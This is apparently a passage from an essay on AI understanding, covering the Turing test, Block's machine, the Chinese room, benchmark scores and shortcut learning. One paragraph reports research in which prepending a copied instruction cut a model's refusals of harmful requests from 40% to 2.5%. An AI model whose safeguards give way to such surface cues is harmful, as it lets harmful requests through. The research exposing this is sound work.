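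The *human* algorithm is less clear. Most adults recall that 5 + 5 is 10 from memory. They may carry digits on paper but work out 47 + 36 in their heads as 50 + 36 − 3. Anyone who claims that a machine uses the same algorithm as people has to specify which people and under what conditions.

That grade is too strong for Mitchell and Krakauer's question. They asked about systems that have correlations in place of human-like concepts, and such systems already work differently from people. Matching answers is too weak a standard, because the table machine meets it. Their question is most interesting if "functionally equivalent" means robust matching.

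### Turing's test and Block's machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the game now called the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a hidden machine from a person. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing seldom used the word "understand" in his essay. One of the few times he did was when he compared the game with oral examinations, which he thought could show whether someone "really understands something" or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

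Turing's own example was an examination about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks the poet whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. By changing the wording, the examiner finds out whether the poet can apply more than one reason.

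How much a Turing test demands therefore depends on the judge. Rapaport borrows a distinction from Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A friendly judge asks the kinds of questions that come up in ordinary chat, so a machine can pass by matching human answers to those. A probing judge looks for questions on which people and machines differ, which comes closer to testing for robust matching. Millière and Buckner report that LLMs now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Rapaport thinks it is more informative to ask whether a system passes many such tests with many judges. He also thinks that whether we take an LLM to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That may be true of the social effects he is concerned with, but the Eliza effect shows that a judge's impression can't settle whether a system understands.

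In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test even with a probing judge. Before an hour-long test, programmers list every sensible conversation that two parties could type in that time. During the test, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line, much as someone might look up a sum in an addition table. The machine matches people in every conversation that fits into the hour, but the programmers did all the thinking when they chose its lines. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

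He argues against the claim that robust matching is enough for intelligence, and his argument would apply equally to understanding. It leaves open whether the same algorithm would be enough.

No LLM could work like Block's machine. Suppose that only ten words could sensibly follow each word of a conversation. There would be 10¹² possible twelve-word openings, several times the number of weights in GPT-3, and 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner add that researchers have found limits to how much language models can memorise.

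This doesn't refute Block. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, and one conceivable exception is enough to defeat a definition. But his argument gives no reason to think that LLMs lack intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that limits on storage even strengthen the Turing test as evidence of intelligence, because a machine too small to store the conversations must have a more compact way of producing them. Likewise, a machine with room for only 200 entries that gets all 10,000 sums right can't be using the full table. It could still be using the estimating method, though, so the storage limit doesn't show that it works as people do.

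Millière and Buckner describe a more serious sceptical position. On this view, LLMs succeed by interpolating between training examples to handle sufficiently similar cases, but fail at extrapolating to cases where the training data offer little or no support. The models would therefore match people's answers on familiar distributions, but not robustly. Unlike Block's argument, this is a claim about actual models that experiments can test.

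### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle rejected all three grades in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's. Searle argued as follows:

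1. The person in the room follows the program and doesn't understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument applies to any program. He considered one that reproduces the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he denied that running it would produce understanding. If he was right, even a machine running the same algorithm as a person might understand nothing.

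The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the person is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply answer that this leaves two systems in one head. If we ask the man in English about his childhood, he will describe his own. If we ask in Chinese, the rules may produce a description of a different childhood, in words he can't read. His not understanding Chinese is therefore weak evidence that the other system doesn't understand it. This seems right as an objection to Searle's inference, but it doesn't establish that the second system understands anything. To show that it does, defenders need a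 positive account of understanding, such as one based on abilities or causal models.

Searle's argument applies to LLMs because a person could in principle do the models' calculations by hand. GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token, or about 350 billion operations. At one operation per second, a single token would take about 11,000 years. It is hard to trust intuitions about what such a process as a whole would understand.

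The argument also applies to every other program, however well it performs and however it works inside, so it can't support the claim that today's models lack something a better program would have. Anyone who accepts it will regard experiments on robust matching as irrelevant to understanding, even those the models pass.

### Understanding as a score

At the opposite extreme from Searle, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by answers to questions. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists of our idea of its practical effects. They say we should accept that a system understands if everything it does fits that claim, and that looking inside it adds nothing useful. They would have to say that Block's machine understands whatever it can answer questions about.

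Their definition begins with a scope, because nobody simply understands; people understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or kettles. A scope is a set of questions with a distribution D over them. A scoring function S gives each answer between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 marks an answer as ridiculous. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

average of S(x, m(x)) ≥ PG, for x drawn from D

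P[S(x, m(x)) = 0] ≤ RID, for x drawn from D

PG is the passing grade, for which Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 0.7. RID is the highest acceptable probability of a ridiculous answer, and it has to be tiny. One way to set it is to require a 95% chance that the system will answer 100 questions without a single ridiculous answer:

(1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95

This gives a limit of about 0.0005, or one ridiculous answer in two thousand. The system may also answer "I don't know", which might score 0 when the question is 1 + 1 but would score highly when it is a famous unsolved problem.

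The conditions resemble those for matching answers, but without h. A system can pass by giving good answers that no person would give, and people can fail. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also require the scope to include natural rewordings of its questions, which adds a little robustness. Larger changes to the questions count only if whoever defines the scope includes them.

It is hard to tell whether a system meets the conditions because any interesting scope contains too many questions to ask, so examiners have to draw a random sample. If a system gives no ridiculous answers to n questions, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of ridiculous answers is below about 3/n. This bound is 0.003 after 1,000 questions, which is six times the limit, and 0.0003 after 10,000, which is low enough. But if three of the 10,000 answers were ridiculous, the bound would rise to 0.0009 and the examiners would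 need a larger sample. The average score is easier to estimate. A score of 0.9 on 1,000 questions is enough to conclude that the true average is at least 0.875. If people judge the answers for $10 each, a sample of 10,000 costs $100,000, and the examiners must repeat the test whenever developers retrain the model.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose reducing the number of test questions by asking the system for explanations. In their example, half of the scope is multiplication and half is literature, and the system supplies its procedure for multiplying. Examiners can check the procedure once and then ask questions only about literature. Compared with drawing questions from the whole scope, they need a quarter as many to estimate the average and about half as many to estimate the rate of ridiculous answers.

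The saving depends on their explicit assumptions that the system actually used the procedure and that it would do so every time. The estimating machine with a stored account of carrying violates the first assumption. They try to avoid such cases by accepting only unambiguous procedures, such as program code. This works well if the system runs the code, but if it only writes the code next to an answer, examiners must either ask the remaining questions or look at how the system produced the answer, which was supposed to be unnecessary.

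Teachers can't set an exam with 10,000 questions, so they ask perhaps twenty, knowing from experience that a pupil who gets those right can usually answer similar ones. Whether this is also true of a machine has to be tested separately, as benchmarks such as ConceptARC do.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham applied their definition in 2024 and concluded that the LLMs of the time understood narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries, but no substantial subject. The definition is still useful because anyone who uses it to claim that a model understands must say which questions they mean and how many mistakes they will allow.

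### How far current models match people

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based computer games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no previous experience solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

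By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The best scores with each harness came from different reasoning settings, but at the highest setting Astra still scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

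The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software. That is fair insofar as both tests used the same model, but a harness can help in two very different ways. Its designers can supply the strategy, as they did in an earlier test that The Decoder describes, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A harness can also preserve the model's own reasoning without supplying any knowledge of the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to every user but rejects software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

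The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In either case, m in the definitions stands for the model together with its harness.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because they don't give the share of games solved. For each level, the score is

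min(1, (human actions / machine actions)²)

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than this player would score about 63%. Because the score can't exceed 100%, a total of 100% means the model was at least as efficient as a good human beginner on every level. It doesn't mean the model played as people do. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

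GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the result, though not which harness produced it. Users complained that the model got stuck in loops during long tasks and stopped to ask odd questions. These complaints are anecdotal, but they concern a different distribution of tasks from the benchmark's.

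An earlier model provides better evidence about changed cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July, reaching 30.2%. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. One private benchmark can't establish that, and the result may not hold for Astra, but we would expect it from a model that matches people's answers less robustly than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

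Reliability is a further problem. Few employers would say that someone who fails at half of their tasks, or even a fifth, has mastered the job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by the model with a given probability. The best-known figures use a probability of 50%, and the horizon is much shorter at higher probabilities. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

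Neither figure is very precise. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for them. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, where a small change in reliability can change the estimate a lot.

Repeated trials give a more direct measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial-analysis benchmark correctly in all five attempts. The model probably gets some questions right every time and others only sometimes. If every question were equally hard, the result would correspond to a success rate of 91% per attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62.

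Benchmarks may also favour tasks on which models do well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic marking selects for clear-cut tasks, whereas real work is messier. He uses OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The data come mainly from one company, but they concern work that somebody wanted done.

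METR has begun to test less clear-cut tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents its latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The human standard there is a professional researcher, who is much harder to match than a first-time player of a computer game.

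## When a correlation is spurious and a solution is a shortcut

A high benchmark score shows only that a model matches people's answers on one distribution of questions. Mitchell and Krakauer use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to show how little such a match can mean. BERT learned by filling in words missing from a text, and researchers could then train it further for a particular task. It is tiny by today's standards, and we can't draw conclusions about current models from its failures, but they illustrate what researchers mean by spurious correlations and shortcuts.

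### BERT and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two other statements, only one of which lets the reason support the claim. In Mitchell and Krakauer's sample item, the claim is that felons should be allowed to vote, and the reason is that someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The first is right, because the car thief is an example of a felon only if stealing a car is a felony.

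To see this, a reader has to put the claim, the reason and the statement together. Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who made the task, concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that nobody could solve it just by looking at which words or phrases occur.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the task's 1,210 training items 20 times, each time from a different random starting point. The median run scored 71.2% on the test and the best scored 77.0%, while guessing would score 50%. People averaged 79.8% with no training on the task and 90.9% with some.

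Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to come so close, so they looked for cues. In 64% of all items, "not" appeared in one statement but not the other, and the statement with "not" was right 61% of the time. That is a weak cue on its own. Someone who always chose the statement with "not", and guessed when it didn't help, would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

On the test items alone, the cue was even weaker, at 52%. But common words such as "is", "do" and "are" were also slightly predictive of the answer, and a network can combine many weak cues.

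Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the statements alone, without the claims or the reasons. This left no argument for a statement to fit, yet the best run still scored 71.2%. Restoring only the reasons raised the best score by about four points, and restoring only the claims raised it by about two. Niven and Kao add these gains to 71 and conclude that cues explain the whole 77%. The sum is shaky because it uses only the best of many runs, and gains from different sources need not be additive.

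Their altered dataset is better evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the other statement the right one. In the copy of the sample item, the claim is that felons should *not* be allowed to vote, and the right answer is "Grand theft auto is not a felony". If "not" marks the right statement in 61 of 100 items, it marks the right one in 39 of their copies, or 100 of 200 overall. The same goes for every other cue in the statements. A model that ignores the claim gives the same answer to an item and its copy, so it gets one of them wrong and scores exactly 50%.

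BERT's median score on the altered data was 50.5%, and its best was 53.3%. It had therefore made almost no use of the claims, which a reader has to know to follow the arguments. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the result as essentially random guessing, but a model could also score 50% by applying its cues consistently, getting 77% of the original items right and the same share of the copies wrong.

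Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for BERT as they trained it. But the human scores come from the original items, and some of the copies read oddly. People might also do worse on an argument that car thieves deserve the vote because they aren't felons, though presumably not as low as 50%.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

BERT had found a rule that worked on the usual items and stopped working when the items changed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts and explain them with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The rules that a network might learn fall into four groups:

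- Rules that fail even on the training pictures, such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel. Moons have white pixels too.
- Rules that work on the training pictures but not on new pictures from the same distribution. A network that had memorised the training pictures would have a rule like this.
- Rules that also work on new pictures from the same distribution, but fail when the distribution changes. These are shortcuts. Going by location is one, and counting white pixels is another, because the stars were bigger than the moons.
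- The intended solution, which is to go by shape. It works wherever the stars and moons are and whatever their size.

The network learned to classify the shapes by location. When Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing. Shape and location predicted the labels equally well in the training pictures, so nothing in them favored shape. A larger collection of pictures doesn't necessarily help. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so millions of photographs will contain the same link between cows and grass as a few hundred.

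Animals and people also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, although rats' eyes can barely do so. The rats were actually smelling the paint. Similarly, a pupil who memorises a chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam may beat a classmate who understands it.

A shortcut therefore produces matching answers, but the match isn't robust. A rule can also fail under new conditions without being a shortcut. The estimating machine makes mistakes with three-digit numbers because its estimate is too coarse, but the size of the sum and its last digit are the right things to work out. The star-and-moon network did use a shortcut, and it failed because location only happened to go with the right answer.

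By definition, a shortcut both fails when conditions change and relies on features other than the intended ones. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers usually describe the wrong features as spuriously correlated with the right answer. They mean at least three different things by this.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. It arises by chance or because a third factor affects both things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the moon as an example. Its phase affects both the brightness of the night and the size of the tide. Tides are largest at full moon, when nights are brightest, and at new moon, when they are darkest. Someone who measured the light on clear nights could therefore predict the tide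 fairly well. But floodlighting the harbour wouldn't move the sea:

P(large tide | bright night) > P(large tide)

P(large tide | do(bright night)) = P(large tide)

The second line needs careful reading, because recognising something usually means inferring a cause from its effects. A doctor may suspect flu because a patient has a fever. Warming someone up doesn't give them flu, but the correlation is still causal because flu produces the fever. A correlation is spurious in the statistical sense only if neither thing affects the other.

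Words in a test item raise a different difficulty. In the argument task, "not" does affect which statement is right, because adding it to a statement usually reverses the meaning and so makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Which of these happens depends on the rest of the argument, so a general preference for statements with "not" doesn't capture this effect.

Machine-learning researchers more often call a correlation spurious because it is unstable. It holds in the training distribution D but not in some other distribution D′:

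P(Y | X) in D ≠ P(Y | X) in D′

By this standard, the link between moonlight and tides is sound because it has always held on clear nights, while the link between "not" and the right statement is spurious because it came from how people happened to write one set of items. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely say which other distributions they have in mind. Researchers can't mean all distributions, because every correlation breaks down in some imaginable one and would then count as spurious.

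Finally, a correlation may be spurious because it involves a feature that the test-maker didn't intend, or that a person wouldn't use. This objection can apply even when the feature leads to correct answers. It is less definite than it sounds, because people in different societies differ in visual perception, and developers often want a system that does better than people.

A well-known network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays illustrates all three meanings. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position showed which hospital an image came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The token doesn't cause pneumonia, relying on it fails at a new hospital, and no doctor would make a diagnosis that way.

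Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers a reason was that the correlation wouldn't generalise, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human wouldn't use it. Only 4% relied on the causal definition. The figures add up to more than 100% because many papers gave several reasons.

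A correlation can be real and stable and still be harmful to use, though harm is a separate matter from understanding. People post a lot of abuse about gay people, so the word "gay" predicts abuse online. But a filter that relies on the word will also remove harmless posts by gay people about their own lives.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user expects. That is true when "spurious" means irrelevant, but less true of the other two meanings. Whether floodlights raise the tide doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, and neither does whether a correlation holds in a set of distributions once a researcher has named them.

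### Whether a single word is ever a fair clue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that in tests of language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the right answer is spurious. The features they mainly have in mind are words. They call a task a competency problem if no feature gives anything away by itself. With two possible answers, this means that

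P(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every feature xᵢ

where y is one of the answers and xᵢ is the presence of a particular word. Everything that helps to find the answer then lies in how the words combine.

Their example is the word "amazing". Most film reviews that contain it are favourable, but a review containing "it's amazing that anyone finished this film" isn't. A company that wants to sort reviews should let its program use the word, but a researcher testing whether the program understands reviews should choose them so that "amazing" appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable ones.

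Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test to find words that break this rule:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p is the share of those cases that have a particular answer, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word gave nothing away. Suppose a word appears 1,000 times and goes with the right answer in 61% of cases, the rate that Niven and Kao found for "not":

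z = (0.61 − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) = 0.11 / 0.0158 ≈ 7

A word unrelated to the answer would almost never produce so high a value. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. There are three answers, so p₀ is 1/3. Because they tested about 28,000 words at once, they used a strict threshold, a z of about 5. Far more words exceeded it than earlier searches had suggested, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near".

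The same 61% gives a z of only 2.2 if the word appears 100 times, and of 22 if it appears 10,000 times. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable cues, even if their writers are no more careless. Gardner and colleagues describe the writers' habits with a simple model. Suppose a writer starts from balanced items but discards a share r of those in which the word goes with the less expected answer. The word will then go with the expected answer at a rate of

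1 / (2 − r)

If a writer discards 36% of these items, the rate is 0.61, and writing more items in the same way does not change it.

To test whether models learn such cues, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model was on average 8 to 15 percentage points more confident in an answer when given the 50 words with the highest z for that answer than when given the 50 with the lowest. The difference was only about 2 points with a different model and a much smaller dataset. As they acknowledge, a single word is an unusual input, so the model may treat these words differently in normal text.

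The z-test shows that a word predicts the answer but not why, so it can't show that the correlation is spurious. Gardner and colleagues adopt the rule that all such correlations are spurious, but they make an exception in a second dataset, where the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "have a photo of Rome", "of Rome" belongs to "photo". A phrase with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun, so the two words nearly determine the answer. Gardner and colleagues don't count this as a flaw in the data. The correlation comes from English grammar rather than from the habits of the people who made the dataset.

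People also use single words as evidence. Someone who could read only the word "amazing" in a torn review could reasonably bet that the reviewer liked the film. Gardner and colleagues' definition is therefore too strict as an account of what a reader who understands may rely on. It still works well as a rule for designing tests, because it removes the easiest way to do well without understanding.

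### Predictive features that people cannot see

Anyone can notice "not" or "amazing" once they look for it, but networks that classify images also use patterns that people can't see. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to mislead a network. In a famous case, a network labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though it still looked like a panda to people. A common explanation was that the networks had learned noise, meaning accidental patterns in their training images.

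Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it wasn't noise. For two kinds of image, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any number f(x) that can be calculated from an image x, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

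average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Furriness might be a robust feature of cats. Ilyas and colleagues were interested in features that are useful but not robust, and they tested whether a network could learn from these alone:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and picked a label at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the image almost invisibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
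3. They put it into a new training set with the label "cat". People still saw a dog, so to them the labels in this set were nonsense.
4. They trained a new network on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network correctly classified 63.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten categories gives 10%, and 87.9% of those in part of another collection, ImageNet. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6%. In a stricter version, all the dogs received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people can see would get the ordinary photographs wrong. Networks trained this way still scored 43.7% and 64.4%. Accidental patterns in the training photographs can't explain these results, because such patterns wouldn't help with new photographs.

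This doesn't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network instead of patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases, and their result requires only that many invisible features are predictive.

These features pass the usual test of stability because they work on new photographs from the same source. They fail if the other distributions include images that an adversary has altered. Nobody would use these features to recognise a cat, but it is harder to say whether they are real properties of cats.

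Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, objects to the assumption that a feature must be either noise or a real property of the thing. It might instead be an artefact, which comes from the method of observation but can still be informative. A lens flare in a photograph helps to show where the sun was, although nothing in the scene had the shape of the flare. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him visual migraines. In those years he had them nowhere else in the country, so the jagged shapes in his vision were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though they weren't a feature of it.

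A feature that people can't see may still be real. Some birds, for example, have an extra kind of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. The features that Ilyas and colleagues found could be real in the same way, or they could be artefacts.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell whether a feature found by a network is real or an artefact. Researchers can trace which design choices in the network produce the feature, and check whether very different methods also find it. They can also test whether changing the feature has the expected effect. Buckner imagines that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, relies on patterns spread along a whole protein chain that people can't grasp. If biologists could alter such a pattern and get the structure they wanted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. This test bears directly on Mitchell and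 Krakauer's argument, because AlphaFold is one of their two examples of what might be a new kind of understanding. Buckner adds that requiring intervention may be too strict for some sciences, and that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose of the investigation.

The answer may also differ from feature to feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible features that are entangled with patterns people recognise from those that are independent artefacts of the dataset. A feature of the first kind might look meaningless only because the method used to find it isolates it from the rest of the pattern.

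### Sentence patterns in newer models

People can't see a regularity spread over millions of sentences, even if they can read every word that a language model reads. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for one such regularity, a link between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its topic. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If questions about countries often have this pattern in the training data, a model may take the pattern as a sign that the answer is a country. When the researchers asked a model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning, it answered "France".

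In a controlled experiment, they further trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then tested the models on the same facts in patterns used for other kinds of fact. Accuracy fell at every size, and most in the largest model, which dropped from 94% to 40%. The middle model dropped from 92% to 51% and the smallest from 93% to 42%. When they kept the pattern but replaced the key words with opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, as often as when they used synonyms.

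Nonsense sentences made of random words in the right pattern produced the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so "France" in reply to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't typical of this experiment. Pattern and subject were also perfectly correlated by design in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that such models can learn the cue and that it can override meaning, but not how often they learn it in ordinary training.

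Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models without training them further. In one task, the models judged the sentiment of short texts, with the instructions reworded using synonyms. GPT-4o scored 69% on the patterns that counted as familiar and 36% on the others. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on the data, so Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative.

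The method has a more basic problem. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. But a model that gets a question wrong will often get a near copy of it wrong too, whatever the reason. So some of the difference between the scores for familiar and unfamiliar patterns comes from how the patterns were sorted.

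They also sent OLMo-2-7B 1,000 harmful requests. It refused 40% of them, but only 2.5% when the request came after an instruction copied from a set of reasoning exercises. They attribute this to the instruction's grammatical pattern. But when they kept the pattern and replaced the words with synonyms, the model refused 35.7%, so the familiar words seem to have mattered more than the grammar. The result still shows a surface cue outweighing the content of a request.

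Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and even Llama-4 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Later models may still rely on cues, though. Some reasoning models have solved ConceptARC puzzles with rules that the benchmark's designers didn't intend. Claude Opus 5's uneven results on the Witness games could also mean that it relies on familiar patterns, but they aren't enough to identify a particular cue.

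### If the correlation never failed

Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that at the scale of LLMs, any test might contain correlations complex enough to allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. Whether such correlations would still count as spurious depends on what "spurious" means and on the range of cases in which they never fail.

| Objection to the correlation | If it never fails in ordinary conditions | If it never fails even when someone deliberately changes the cue |
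|---|---|---|
| It is unstable | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| It is not causal | May still apply | No longer applies |
| It is not what a person would use | May still apply | May still apply |

A correlation that never fails is stable by definition, and a rule based on it isn't a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because a shortcut has to fail somewhere. But we can only observe that a correlation hasn't failed yet. Buckner recalls a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. If that date is still to come, every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two statements imply different colours later. To choose between them, we need some reason beyond the perfect record to expect a pattern to continue, such as knowledge of what makes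 emeralds green.

The causal objection can hold even when a correlation has always predicted correctly. Moonlight could predict the tide on every clear night and still be useless to someone who wanted to change the tide. The correlation fails only when somebody changes the light artificially, for example by switching on floodlights. If the tide rose and fell with the floodlights, we would have to accept that light affects the sea. A correlation that holds even under such changes is therefore no longer spurious in the statistical sense.

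A language model can be tested on questions about deliberate changes, such as "Would floodlights raise the tide?", because they are text like any other question. Suppose a model kept answering them correctly, even for arrangements that nobody had written about before. It would have learned to do so from correlations between words, but those correlations would have to reflect cause and effect in the world. Even someone who thinks that understanding requires a causal model would then find it hard to say what was spurious about the correlations, whatever they thought of the model's inner workings.

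However well a correlation works, one can still object that a person wouldn't use it. But if it never fails, even under deliberate changes, this objection shows only that the machine works differently from us, which Mitchell and Krakauer already assumed in their question. Test-makers can still complain that a test measured something other than what they meant it to measure, as the makers of the argument task could after BERT scored 77%. That is a good reason to change the test, but it isn't evidence that a rule is defective if it keeps working under every deliberate change.

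## Tests of whether success on one task carries over to others

Teachers assume that a pupil who can define a haiku can also recognise and write one. BERT's score on the argument task shows that such assumptions can fail for a machine. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models that succeed at one task also succeed at others that, in people, depend on the same understanding.

### Performance and underlying competence

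Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Dennett uses "competence" to mean the ability to do a thing well, so "underlying competence" is a safer name for the cognitive scientists' notion.

Good performance can suggest more competence than there is. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away. An official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping.

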